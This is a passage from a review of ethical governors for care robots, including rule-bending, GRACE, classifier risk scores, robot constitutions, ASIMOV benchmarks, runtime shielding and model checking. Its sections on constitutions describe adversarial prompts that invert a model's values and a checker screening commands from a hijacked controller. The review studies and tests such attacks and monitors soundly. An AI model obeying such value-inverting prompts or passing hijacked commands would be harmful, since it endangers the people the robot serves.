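The Andersons and a colleague later connected GenEth to a simulator for Nao robots. According to Dennis and Fisher, the simulated robot chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. It kept re-evaluating these actions on eight features, such as harm, good, respect for autonomy and readiness, with 15 pairs of actions to compare each time.

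Treating a low battery as an ethical matter is sensible, because a robot with no charge can't give reminders. Dennis and Fisher find it odd, though, to put readiness, which a robot can measure from its battery, beside something as abstract as "good". The principle treats both as numbers, although someone has to estimate the number for "good".

### Breaking a rule for somebody's good

People at work sometimes break a rule on purpose because following it would hurt a client or colleague. Researchers call this pro-social rule bending. Ramanayake and Nallur have built it into a governor for care robots, which works in four steps:

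1. It checks each possible action against fixed rules.
2. It scores the action for values such as the resident's wellbeing and autonomy.
3. It finds the most similar cases that a care expert has judged, along with the value the expert was trying to protect.
4. If the expert's cases favour breaking a rule, it checks whether doing so suits the robot's "character", a set of adjustable numbers for how much the robot cares about each value.

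The robot breaks the rule only if the expert cases and the character both support it.

*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) tests this in a simulated home. A resident tells the robot not to follow her into the bathroom, where she usually spends about ten minutes. The robot can wait outside, go in or leave to recharge. The simulation compares the rule-bending robot with one that only follows rules and one that only adds up scores:

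| What happens | Rules only | Scores only | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comes out after 10 minutes | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| She never comes out | Keeps waiting | Goes in after a long wait | Goes in after about 15 minutes |
| She comes out after 20 minutes | Waits | Waits | Goes in for no reason |
| The battery is nearly empty | Doesn't check on her | Leaves her to recharge | Stays as long as it can, recharges, then checks |

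In a fifth case, the resident had a history of injury in the bathroom, and the rule-bending robot took this into account.

The robot that never checks on a collapsed woman is clearly the worst, but its designers deliberately gave it incomplete rules. With an exception for visits longer than 15 minutes, it would have gone in at about the same time as the rule-bending robot.

The needless intrusion is harder to fix. After 15 minutes, the robot cannot tell from outside the door whether the woman has collapsed or is taking her time. It goes in at roughly one standard deviation above the average length of her visits. If those lengths follow a bell curve, about one ordinary visit in six lasts longer than that, so she could expect the robot to walk in on her most days. A care worker would knock, but knocking was not among the robot's three actions. Adding it would help more here than improving the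 robot's judgment about when to break the rule.

### Turning the dial on character

The robot in the bathroom test had a fixed character, with wellbeing set to 9 out of 10 and autonomy to 3. Ramanayake and Nallur varied the robot's character in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, where the resident acknowledges reminders to take a dose but never takes it. The robot's rules require it to report this to a care worker, but it can instead keep reminding her or just record the missed dose.

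The designers also chose the scores here. Reporting the resident gets −0.7 for autonomy, and recording the dose gets +0.5. A follow-up reminder gets −0.1 multiplied by the number of follow-ups so far. A reminder therefore scores as badly as a report only when that number reaches seven, though some residents would surely prefer one report to that many reminders.

Character sets how low a score the robot tolerates. If it wants to break a rule for her wellbeing, the lowest acceptable autonomy score is

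(C − 10) / 10,

where C is the importance of autonomy from 1 to 10. With C at 3, the limit is −0.7, which just allows the robot to disobey her. With C at 4, the limit is −0.6 and the robot has to obey. One notch on the dial decides it.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested robots with four different characters on six cases, which combined three levels of medical importance with either no earlier missed doses or two. An elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience supplied the expert opinions. In three of the cases, all four robots alerted the care worker the first time the patient acknowledged a reminder but didn't act on it. Two of these cases involved a vital drug such as insulin, and in the third the patient had already missed two doses of a moderately important drug.

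The robot's character affected what it did in the milder cases. With an unimportant drug and no missed doses, a robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk eventually just recorded the dose. One that valued wellbeing alerted the care worker. A third valued autonomy but disliked risk, so instead of recording the dose and leaving her alone, it kept reminding her, which fits poorly with respecting her autonomy. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this isn't ideal, but say it is predictable because it's in character.

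Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Nearly all the ratings were between 3 and 5. They averaged 4.5 in the three cases where all the robots followed the rule and alerted the care worker, and 3.7 in the three where character mattered.

The ratings also depend on the robot's character, because the ethicists had to take it into account. In one case, all four robots behaved identically, yet one ethicist rated them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The ethicist gave the lower ratings to the robots with the strongest preference for autonomy, expecting them to overrule the expert. A rating of 5 may therefore mean that the robot did the right thing, or only that it did what a robot with that character would do.

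Ramanayake and Nallur want facilities to choose a robot character that suits their ethical standards. This takes much less work than writing new rules for every care home, and residents in different places want different things. But the facility's choice would determine how much a particular resident's own wishes count. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the simulation as deliberately simplified and not meant for real use.

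### Reasons instead of scores

GRACE, a governor described in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), uses no scores. It keeps moral reasons in a module separate from task planning. The moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, such as "protect this information". The planner, which may be a language model, chooses a specific action to suit its task, and a guard blocks that action if it doesn't fit a permitted kind. The moral module stores reasons as rules of thumb, with priorities among some of them. When the machine acts wrongly, a human adviser or committee tells it what it should have done and why, and the module adds the reason.

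One example is a hypothetical AI therapist. It starts with a reason to protect private information and a stronger reason to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds a reason to report such risks and ranks it above privacy.

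Then the patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. The module now ranks the reason to report harm above privacy, but it has never compared that reason with the patient's wishes, because he hadn't expressed any the first time. It therefore permits both reporting and not intervening, and leaves the choice to the planner.

Jahn and colleagues see some merit in this, since the planner can estimate how serious the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. But they built GRACE because they didn't trust opaque planners with moral decisions, and here the planner makes the most important one. The case is also predictable, since any clinician asked to write rules for a therapist would have thought of a suicidal patient who doesn't want to be stopped.

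Nobody has yet tested the whole architecture. Jahn and colleagues point to two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and say they are developing a full open-source version. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the machine follows its norms and whether it can learn from real human overseers.

The reinforcement-learning work began with *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which proposed the method. Dargasz (2025) built a prototype in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her simulated robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them. At first it ignores a drowning person. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had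 a reason to help, and it adds that reason to its theory.

In her initial experiments, the robot learned its reasons from this feedback and acted on them. However, the judge was a program that followed rules, so the experiments tested whether a robot can learn a consistent set of reasons from a consistent teacher. Human overseers may not be consistent.

Dargasz also argues that if the robot has learned to rank rescue above not pushing people, it is arguably justified in pushing someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Many people would see that as a reason to change the ranking. The robot's explanation would be clear and complete whether or not the ranking was good, so tracing a decision to its reasons doesn't show that the reasons are good.

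### Whose judgments should the robot learn?

All these systems need someone to judge the cases. GenEth uses ethicists, Ramanayake and Nallur used one practitioner, and GRACE accepts whoever has the authority. Arkin's group also considered ordinary people. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports 100 responses from the public and 22 from ethics experts. Respondents judged whether it is acceptable for a robot to deceive an older adult sorting pills, to keep them engaged, or a child playing Connect Four, for instance by losing on purpose.

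The public gave their own opinions, while the experts had to answer according to several theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public were significantly less willing to allow deception in pill sorting than in the game, and so were the experts under every theory except social justice. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only for the experts' answers under the ethics of care.

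That result rests on very few experts, because the statistical test counts only those who answered differently for the two tasks. The exact test gives the published p-value of 0.03125 if six experts did so and all leaned the same way, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03125. The p-value for Kantian ethics, 0.0625, corresponds to five such experts, so one more could have made that result significant too.

Chen and colleagues compared the two tasks within each group but didn't test whether the public and the experts differed, so the surveys can't show which group a robot should learn from. They do suggest that both groups would be wary of deceiving someone about her pills, which is useful for a care robot. But 22% of the experts' responses about pill-sorting and 38% of those about the game were "uncertain", and the analysis left these out. A robot that learned only from the remaining answers would be more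 certain than the experts were.

The team planned to build on these answers to program robots, although the scenarios described people dealing with other people. In *A Metaethical Reflection*, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner ask whether a robot should reach the same conclusions as a human. People may have good reasons to put their families first, for example, but it isn't obvious that a robot should. Anderson and Anderson are more hopeful and think we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

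### Can a principle handle what no rule foresaw?

A principle can handle new combinations of familiar considerations. A blood-pressure tablet's scores probably fall between those of the painkiller and the insulin, so the robot can rank its options even if nobody has judged a case involving the tablet. A designer who relies on rules may have to add another exception for the tablet.

Principles also can't account for a consideration that nobody scored. Suppose the woman leaves the pills she refused on the table, and her visiting grandson reaches for them. A robot that weighs only her safety and autonomy would keep respecting her refusal, because neither has changed. GenEth can add a duty to protect visitors, but only after an ethicist has thought of a case that requires it.

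A bad principle is also harder to notice than a missing rule. If no rule applies, the robot carries on as before, and a record can show that no rule fired. A principle nearly always returns an answer, along with a clause and a supporting case, even when they fit the situation poorly.

Anderson and Anderson reply that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. GenEth can help the ethicists find out whether they see different features, degrees or weights. This is probably the best use of the program, but people do it away from the robot. The robot would still need some way to recognize a contested case.

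Ramanayake and Nallur reply that rules, scores and expert cases make up for each other's faults. The bathroom simulation partly supports this, since the rule protected the woman's privacy on an ordinary visit and the expert cases sent the robot in when she didn't come out. GRACE instead relies on correction, which suits small mistakes that people notice in time but not the case of the patient on his way to the park, who can't wait for the adviser to review it.

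Borenstein and colleagues are more cautious. They think it may be justifiable to program robots to follow formal laws and codes, such as the clinical manuals that the intervening governor is based on. For now, they see too many problems with deploying robots that try to reason morally like humans. This is surprising because the group includes Arkin, whose own project surveyed people's moral judgments to guide robots.

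A care robot can use rules to settle what it must never do and what the patient has consented to, then use a principle to rank the remaining options. It could also hand the decision to a person when a situation differs too much from the judged cases. Ramanayake and Nallur's software already records how far each new situation is from the cases it used, so an engineer could set a limit on that distance. The limit would catch the most unusual situations but not every mistake. In the insulin example, the comparison that went wrong was only one point away from a case the ethicist had judged.

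## Trained classifiers and language models as the judge

A learned judge is a trained classifier or language model that decides whether conduct is acceptable. It can assess a situation from a description or a video, even if nobody has written a rule for it. A rule or a scored duty protects the grandson who reaches for the refused pills only if somebody thought of that case in advance. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a test for such models partly from hospital injury reports. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate how severe it could be and decide whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

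An engineer can find a missing exception by reading a written rule, but a trained classifier or language model has no such rule to read. Tests may show that it is wrong in one case out of ten without showing which future cases it will get wrong.

### A risk score from one sentence

In March 2026, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, described a governor of this kind for a robot arm. Its judge is DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained it further on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a dataset of short texts about acceptable and unacceptable actions. The governor reads a sentence describing the arm's next task and then works in four steps:

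1. The classifier gives a probability, p, that the task is unsafe. The probability that it is acceptable is 1 − p.
2. The governor calculates the uncertainty, U, which is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities.
3. It calculates the variance, V, of the two probabilities.
4. It combines them into a risk score, R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V. If R is below a threshold, the arm does the task. Otherwise the arm moves to a "safe pose", a preset position meant to prevent harm.

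The paper gives no value for the threshold and no formula for the variance. Its reported scores go up to about 0.67, which fits a variance that divides by n − 1, or V = 2(p − 0.5)² for two probabilities. Dividing by n would cap R at 0.65.

Suppose the classifier gives a task an 80% chance of being unsafe. Then U is 0.2, V is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, and R is 0.48 + 0.04 + 0.036 = 0.556. With a threshold of 0.5, the arm would move to its safe pose. Other values of p give these scores:

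| p (unsafe) | Uncertainty | Variance | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The two extra terms, apparently meant to add caution in doubtful cases, never affect which tasks the governor blocks. R always rises with p, so any threshold on R blocks the same tasks as some threshold on p alone. For example, a limit of 0.4 on R is the same as a limit of 0.5 on p. The threshold comparison is also the only explicit rule in the published algorithm, which is very little for a governor that its designers call "neuro-symbolic", meaning it combines a trained network with written logic.

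This governor intervenes by putting the robot in a safe pose, so it can only stop actions. That suits an arm that is about to swing a knife near somebody, but not one that is holding up a woman who has started to fall. For a robot that mediates by talking, the safe pose would be silence, so the governor could not make it respond to an insult.

### Missing a third of the unsafe actions

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut report how the classifier did on 2,782 descriptions:

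| | Judged acceptable | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

It was right in 2,039 cases, or 73%. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe actions, about one third, and raised a false alarm on 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones, about 22%.

The governor misses unsafe actions at a higher rate than it wrongly flags acceptable ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call it a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter would accept many false alarms in order to miss very few unsafe actions. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms, and there are already far too many for a care session. In the hypothetical hour with 600 short windows and two real breaches, the same error rates would produce about 129 false alarms and 1.3 correct ones.

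The training curves suggest another problem, which is overconfidence. Loss measures how little probability a model gave to the right answers, so lower is better. It fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples, but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the validation examples, which the classifier hadn't trained on. A model that answered "50%" every time would score about 0.69, assuming the usual natural logarithm. By the end of training, the classifier's probabilities for new descriptions were therefore worse than a constant 50%, even if most of its verdicts were right. This happens when a model gives very high probability to wrong answers. It is a serious fault here because the risk score treats p as a real estimate of danger.

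The designers acknowledge the overfitting and say that the governor needs to generalize better before large-scale use. They also say that it judges the intent of a task and leaves physical hazards to other controllers. They tested it only on text descriptions of simulated tasks. "Carry the tray to the table" gets the same score whether the path is clear or the woman with Parkinson's is standing in it. They plan to add vision and sensors for nearby people.

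### Rules in plain English

Larger models can take a picture of the scene and a set of written rules along with the description. The rules can now be in English. According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't program Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because the laws were in English. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of a model's prompt. The model then gets an image, some context and an instruction for the robot, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution.

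Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, had models write most of the rules:

1. They start with an ordinary image of a home or office, taken from a robot's or a person's point of view.
2. A model suggests a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, plus rules that would prevent the bad ones.
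4. Software merges the rules, leaving out any that overlap or conflict with earlier ones.
5. A model invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats the process.

Amending resembles adding hedge clauses to a SLEEC rule, except that a model generates the exceptions. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human, which could rule out life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimize harm.

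The same process produced test questions for the ASIMOV benchmark. It has questions about images, questions based on American emergency-room reports, and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or not. Sermanet and colleagues measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched those labels. They also ran an "adversary" version, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still following its constitution.

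| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the constitution in that row beats having none by only about four points, and a constitution of 929 characters does slightly better. The long one mainly helps when somebody has corrupted the model. Even then, as Sermanet and colleagues point out, the comparison with no constitution is uneven, because without one the model had to judge whether an instruction was desirable, and the adversary prompt reverses that judgment.

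They also argue that people can read and edit a constitution, but they admit that the winning one, which is as long as a short novel, is too long for people to analyse and slows the model down. A care home would be better off with the short constitution and a few rules of its own.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports a larger gain on dilemmas from science fiction, where agreement with people rose from 79.4% to 95.8% with the best constitution. Stories about rebellious machines are a fair source of hard cases, but we can probably learn little from them about a dispute over medication.

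### A banana, an egg and seven driving commands

In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues had a model watch a tabletop through a video call and check instructions against its constitution. It allowed a knife to be used to cut a banana. When a hand lay on the cutting board instead, it gave a violation score of 92%, cited the rule against harming living things and suggested moving the hand. On another occasion it rejected cutting the banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the egg decision as a moral judgment that some people share, but the banana decision was plainly a mistake, because the model applied a sensible rule to the wrong object.

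They also tested whether a second model could stop bad commands from a robot's main model after an attacker had taken control of it. The test used seven driving situations, such as hitting a pedestrian or plunging off a bridge. The checker caught all seven commands with some constitutions, and with the right prompts it did so without any constitution. But every command was bad, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. A test for a care robot also needs to include harmless commands, such as fetching a glass of water, because a robot that refuses them isn't safe in any useful sense.

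Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the checker in a "safety brain", a guarded module that screens every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. This module would be a governor that uses a learned model as its judge. They tested only the checker and left the full system for future work.

The questions in these test sets cover whether an instruction is desirable, what could injure someone, and how an AI should act in a dilemma. None of the sets covers how two people treat each other. Some of the generated rules concern manners, including one requiring respectful and polite communication, but they apply to the robot's own conduct. A constitution might therefore help a mediator robot reject a rude remark it was about to make, but the scores are not evidence that the model would detect a caregiver humiliating a patient.

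### Spotting the last moment to intervene

The test with the child and the pill belongs to ASIMOV-2.0, which is closer to the intervening governor's job because it tests when to step in. Jindal and colleagues generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation turns dangerous. Five people marked the last moment when intervening could have prevented the injury, and the team kept only the 287 videos on which those five roughly agreed.

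The best model at this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. At the woman's walking pace, half a second is 25 cm, which could determine whether her foot gets wet. The real task is also harder than the test, because a robot has to decide before it knows whether there will be an accident. The test question is about an injury that the intervention "could have prevented", so a model can presumably work backwards from the accident.

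The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models identified the type of risk in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. When the scenario was a video, accuracy at recognizing risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The top score for judging how an action would affect the risk was 74%. A care robot depends on these two weaker skills, since it has to watch a room and choose an action.

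Those models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's next reasoning model for robots is better at recognizing risks and when to intervene. It gives spilled liquid on a floor as an example of a hazard a robot should understand. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (July 2026), Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests to operate the robot and asks a person for help when uncertain.

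The announcement gives no scores for the new benchmark. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), claims significant gains in safety without giving figures, and tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare. Observing a patient sort pills would probably count as safety-critical work.

### Changing an action before it happens

A constitution check mostly approves or rejects an action, but runtime shielding can also correct it. A separate mechanism intercepts each action the robot's main controller proposes and predicts whether it would break a constraint. If so, the mechanism changes the action as little as possible or hands control to a simpler backup before the robot moves. This works the same way however engineers trained the main controller.

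Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, want to carry this over to language models in therapy, schools and care. Like Batzorig and colleagues, they worry about harm that builds up over many small steps, here the replies in a conversation. In their formal version, an action a is admissible in situation s if

f(s, a, ξ) is in S_safe for every possible ξ,

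where f gives the next situation, ξ stands for whatever the system can't predict, and S_safe is the set of acceptable situations.

For a robot arm, engineers can put limits on ξ, such as how fast a person can reach into its path. In a conversation, the condition taken literally would rule out every remark, and silence too, because any of them might hurt a patient.

Ramnauth and colleagues therefore use an approximation called the Grounded Observer. A language model drafts a reply, software scores the draft and the conversation so far, and an "observer" compares the scores with a set of constraints. In their example, the user's frustration score of 0.82 is high enough to trigger a constraint that the reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy. The observer rejects a draft that scores 0.21. A draft that scores 0.47 falls short by only 0.03, so it passes if the designers allow a margin of 0.05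 but not if they allow 0.01. After a rejection, the model gets feedback and tries again. If it keeps failing, the system can use a prepared reply.

This would improve on the intervening governor, which picks a phrase at random. "Let's calm down now" would probably score low on empathy, and the observer would request a kinder phrase. In the example, the frustration score comes from the dialogue, so a masked face wouldn't distort it. But a margin of 0.01 is meaningful only if the scores are accurate to about 0.01, and software that rates empathy is unlikely to be that accurate. Ramnauth and colleagues concede that their framework offers no absolute guarantee and may fail silently when it misreads someone's feelings.

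Ramnauth and colleagues describe using it in real settings. One robot was placed in the homes of autistic adults to help them practise small talk. It skipped a session if its camera detected several people and its microphone picked up a conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues write that the most important safety behaviour was often to do nothing. A mediator robot can't use the same test, because it normally works with two people who are talking to each other.

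Another robot helped calm upset children at a primary school. It sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, which an ordinary politeness rule would have forbidden. A higher-level observer decided when the robot should speak, stay silent or change activity. These projects show that the design can run outside a laboratory but, as Ramnauth and colleagues accept, not that it works better than other safeguards.

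### Who should judge the pill sorting?

The shouting woman gets up and walks towards the water, which is six seconds away. Once SLEEC@run.time had its conditions, it returned a response in 76 milliseconds on average. If a large model took two seconds to assess the scene (an invented figure), she would have walked a metre by then, leaving four seconds for her to hear a warning and stop. A smaller model running on the robot would be quicker but probably less accurate. In the text part of ASIMOV-2.0, GPT-5's two smaller versions were 5% and 20% worse than the full model at recognizing risks.

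A two-second delay matters less for a remark about her mood. Ramnauth and colleagues report that people sometimes took their robot's short delays for thoughtful pauses, but they warn that a late reply to a distressed child can seem dismissive and make things worse.

Written rules are more consistent than language models. The yelling rule gives the same answer every time her voice is 12 dB above its baseline for six seconds. A language model may treat "she yelled at her husband" and "she raised her voice to her husband" differently, though both describe the same moment. Its answers can also vary between runs, and may change when the supplier updates the model. Repeating each test is one way to check. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gives six recent models four unsafe robot instructions, 20 times each, and counts the refusals. Twenty trials will expose a model that often complies, but a model that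 complies one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of refusing all 20 times.

A consistent rule can still be inaccurate. The yelling rule would also fire every time the woman laughed loudly for six seconds, whereas a language model might recognize the laughter. This is the best reason to use a language model, and somebody should test whether it can do this in real conversations between patients and caregivers.

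The methods also differ in how well they explain their verdicts. A designer can trace a remark about yelling to its rule, but can't tell whether the risk score of 0.556 was high because of the knife, the patient or an odd turn of phrase. A model with a constitution explains more, because it can cite a rule, give a reason and suggest a fix. The citation let people see at once what had gone wrong with the banana. But the model generates its reason as text, and a plausible reason may not be what produced the verdict. GRACE avoids this problem because its stored reasons produce the verdict.

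For the pill sorting, a written rule should trigger the warning about the floor, because a rule is fast and somebody can check it in advance. A learned judge could then review the less urgent remarks before the robot makes them. If the judge wrongly rejects one, the robot stays quiet for a moment, which does the couple very little harm. The judge shouldn't decide by itself that the woman or her husband has behaved badly until somebody has measured how often it gets that wrong.

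## Verifying the layer, keeping records and preventing tampering

Engineers can check written rules in advance with model checking. They build a model of the control layer and state a property that should always hold. A program then tests the property in every state the model can reach, where a state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks. If the property fails, the program reports the sequence of events that led to the failure.

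The intervening governor would suit this method because it is small. Its twelve true-or-false statements have at most 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, although a model would also have to track which remarks had failed. The checker could test the property "whenever the safety rule fires, the robot gives a spoken warning". It would find that the property fails once the filter has removed the only safety phrase, and would report a sequence in which the robot warns of the first danger but stays silent at the second. Testing each rule once would miss this fault because the first warning works.

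### Proofs about the consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine, which simulates a robot's options and picks the least harmful. The e-puck robot's engine was written in Python, but their checker needed Java, so they rewrote the engine as a logical agent, a program whose beliefs and choices the checker can inspect. The agent gives each outcome a severity, keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for people, and then selects from these the ones that are best for the robot.

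They first placed the agent in a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two people started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. But a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

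A second program calculated that one person never fell and the other fell about 72% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, close to its goal, which left the second person on the other side of the hole. These odds apply only to the grid, where the robot could reach any square in one step, and they differ greatly from the results with physical e-pucks.

Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without any world around it. They gave it four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. The checker covered every combination and proved properties such as these:

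- If the chosen action puts a person in the hole, so does every other action.
- If the chosen action puts the robot in the hole, every other action puts a person or the robot in the hole, or involves a person in a collision.

The second property doesn't rule out needless damage to the robot. Suppose the robot would bump into a person whether it stood still or drove into the hole. An engine that chose the hole would wreck the robot without preventing the collision, yet it would satisfy the property because standing still also involves a collision. The real engine would stand still because it considers the robot's safety next, but this property alone doesn't prove that.

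The first property also has a limit, because no outcome in the test included harm to more than one person. The engine is meant to add up harm across several people. With the e-puck's scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, bumping into three people scores 12. The engine would therefore let one person fall into the hole to avoid collisions with three others.

Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that their engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for a home where privacy and a duty to report can conflict.

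### A week was not enough for three options

A proof about a program rewritten for a checker may not apply to the program on the robot. Bremner and colleagues reduced this risk for their Nao robot by having software translate the ethical part of its Python code into a form that the checker could read. They then tried to prove that the layer put the person's safety first, orders second and the robot's safety third, as intended.

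| Options compared | Assumption | States in the model | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Too many to finish | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Preferences never form a circle | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Without the assumption that preferences never form a circle, the checker quickly found that the layer might choose nothing, because if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no best option. GenEth's ranking for insulin had such a circle. Bremner and colleagues argue that one can't arise here because their layer compares distances and times, so they told the checker to leave these cases out. They also suggest a monitor that would detect when an assumption behind the proof fails in the real world, so that the robot could react.

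In the team's rescue demonstrations, however, the layer compared five options, two from the ordinary controller and three from the planner. They consider a proof for three options enough because the planner adds three. The result probably extends to five if preferences can't be circular, but the published proof doesn't cover that case.

### Ethan's least bad plan

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes Ethan, a program that chooses between plans when something unexpected happens to an unmanned aircraft. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or a rule of the air. Ethan then ranks the plans using a policy that depends on the context. It does not rank plans in normal flight, because its designers assume that testing or verification has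 already made ordinary behaviour ethical.

According to Dennis and Fisher, model checking showed that Ethan selects a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse. Suppose an aircraft loses its engine and can either break a rule of the air to reach an empty field or come down in a park full of people. Ethan would break the rule. But if the planner's map shows the park as empty, the planner won't label that plan as a collision with people, and Ethan will choose the park even though the proof is correct.

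### What the proofs leave out

In a workshop talk, Fisher explained that verifying such an agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. Such a proof assumes the evidence is correct, and it also depends on the model of the person. If the model assumes that the woman stops when the robot warns her, a proof that warnings keep her safe doesn't apply if she keeps walking.

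The property being checked can also be wrong. As printed, Bremner and colleagues' formula for the first priority reverses the two tasks, so it requires that the chosen task never be safer for the person than the alternative. This is presumably a misprint, since their layer would immediately fail that test. But a checker would test a reversed property just as it would the correct one, so someone has to compare the formula with its intended meaning.

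Deciding what the formula should mean is harder still. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask which properties a machine ethics system should have when some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that asking stakeholders for their values isn't enough to guarantee that the system is correct. Engineers could probably prove that a robot with the intervening governor always asks a patient who has left her seat to come back, but the proof wouldn't show that the robot has any right to ask.

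*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI's development. It also describes a temporal logic by Priya and Rao, which can express requirements on behaviour over time. Care robots need such requirements because a rule such as "no more than three reminders in an evening" limits a whole sequence of actions. The paper also summarizes work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse a drone's behaviour, including when its surroundings change.

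*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between points according to fixed rules. It aims at both verification, which means checking whether a system follows its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification is right. Validation can be done, for instance, by comparing the system's choices with those of ethicists.

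Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut note that formal approaches offer strong guarantees but may scale badly and make little use of context learned from data. When Bremner and colleagues went from two options to three, the number of states grew by a factor of more than 1,400, even with the simplifying assumption. Engineers should therefore keep a care robot's safety rules few and separate, so that they can check those rules fully even if they can only test the rest of the system.

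### Recording why the robot spoke

Some faults will get past any check, and people will then need to find out what happened. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recording must include the internal states of the ethical governor, so that an investigator can find out why it made a wrong decision.

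*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft standard for a module that receives data from the robot but can't affect its behaviour. The module must store a responsible person's name and contact details, but each record of the robot's operation only has to contain times, the record's size and a checksum. Sensor readings, spoken replies and decisions are optional, and a decision is recorded as a numerical code with an optional reason.

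To reconstruct what the mediator robot did in the pill-sorting case, an investigator would need more than that:

| What to record | Pill-sorting example | Place in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Her voice at 72 dB, an empty seat | Optional sensor fields |
| Evidence | "The patient may be in danger" is true | Reason for a decision, or a field the maker defines |
| Rules that fired | Safety and yelling | Reason for a decision |
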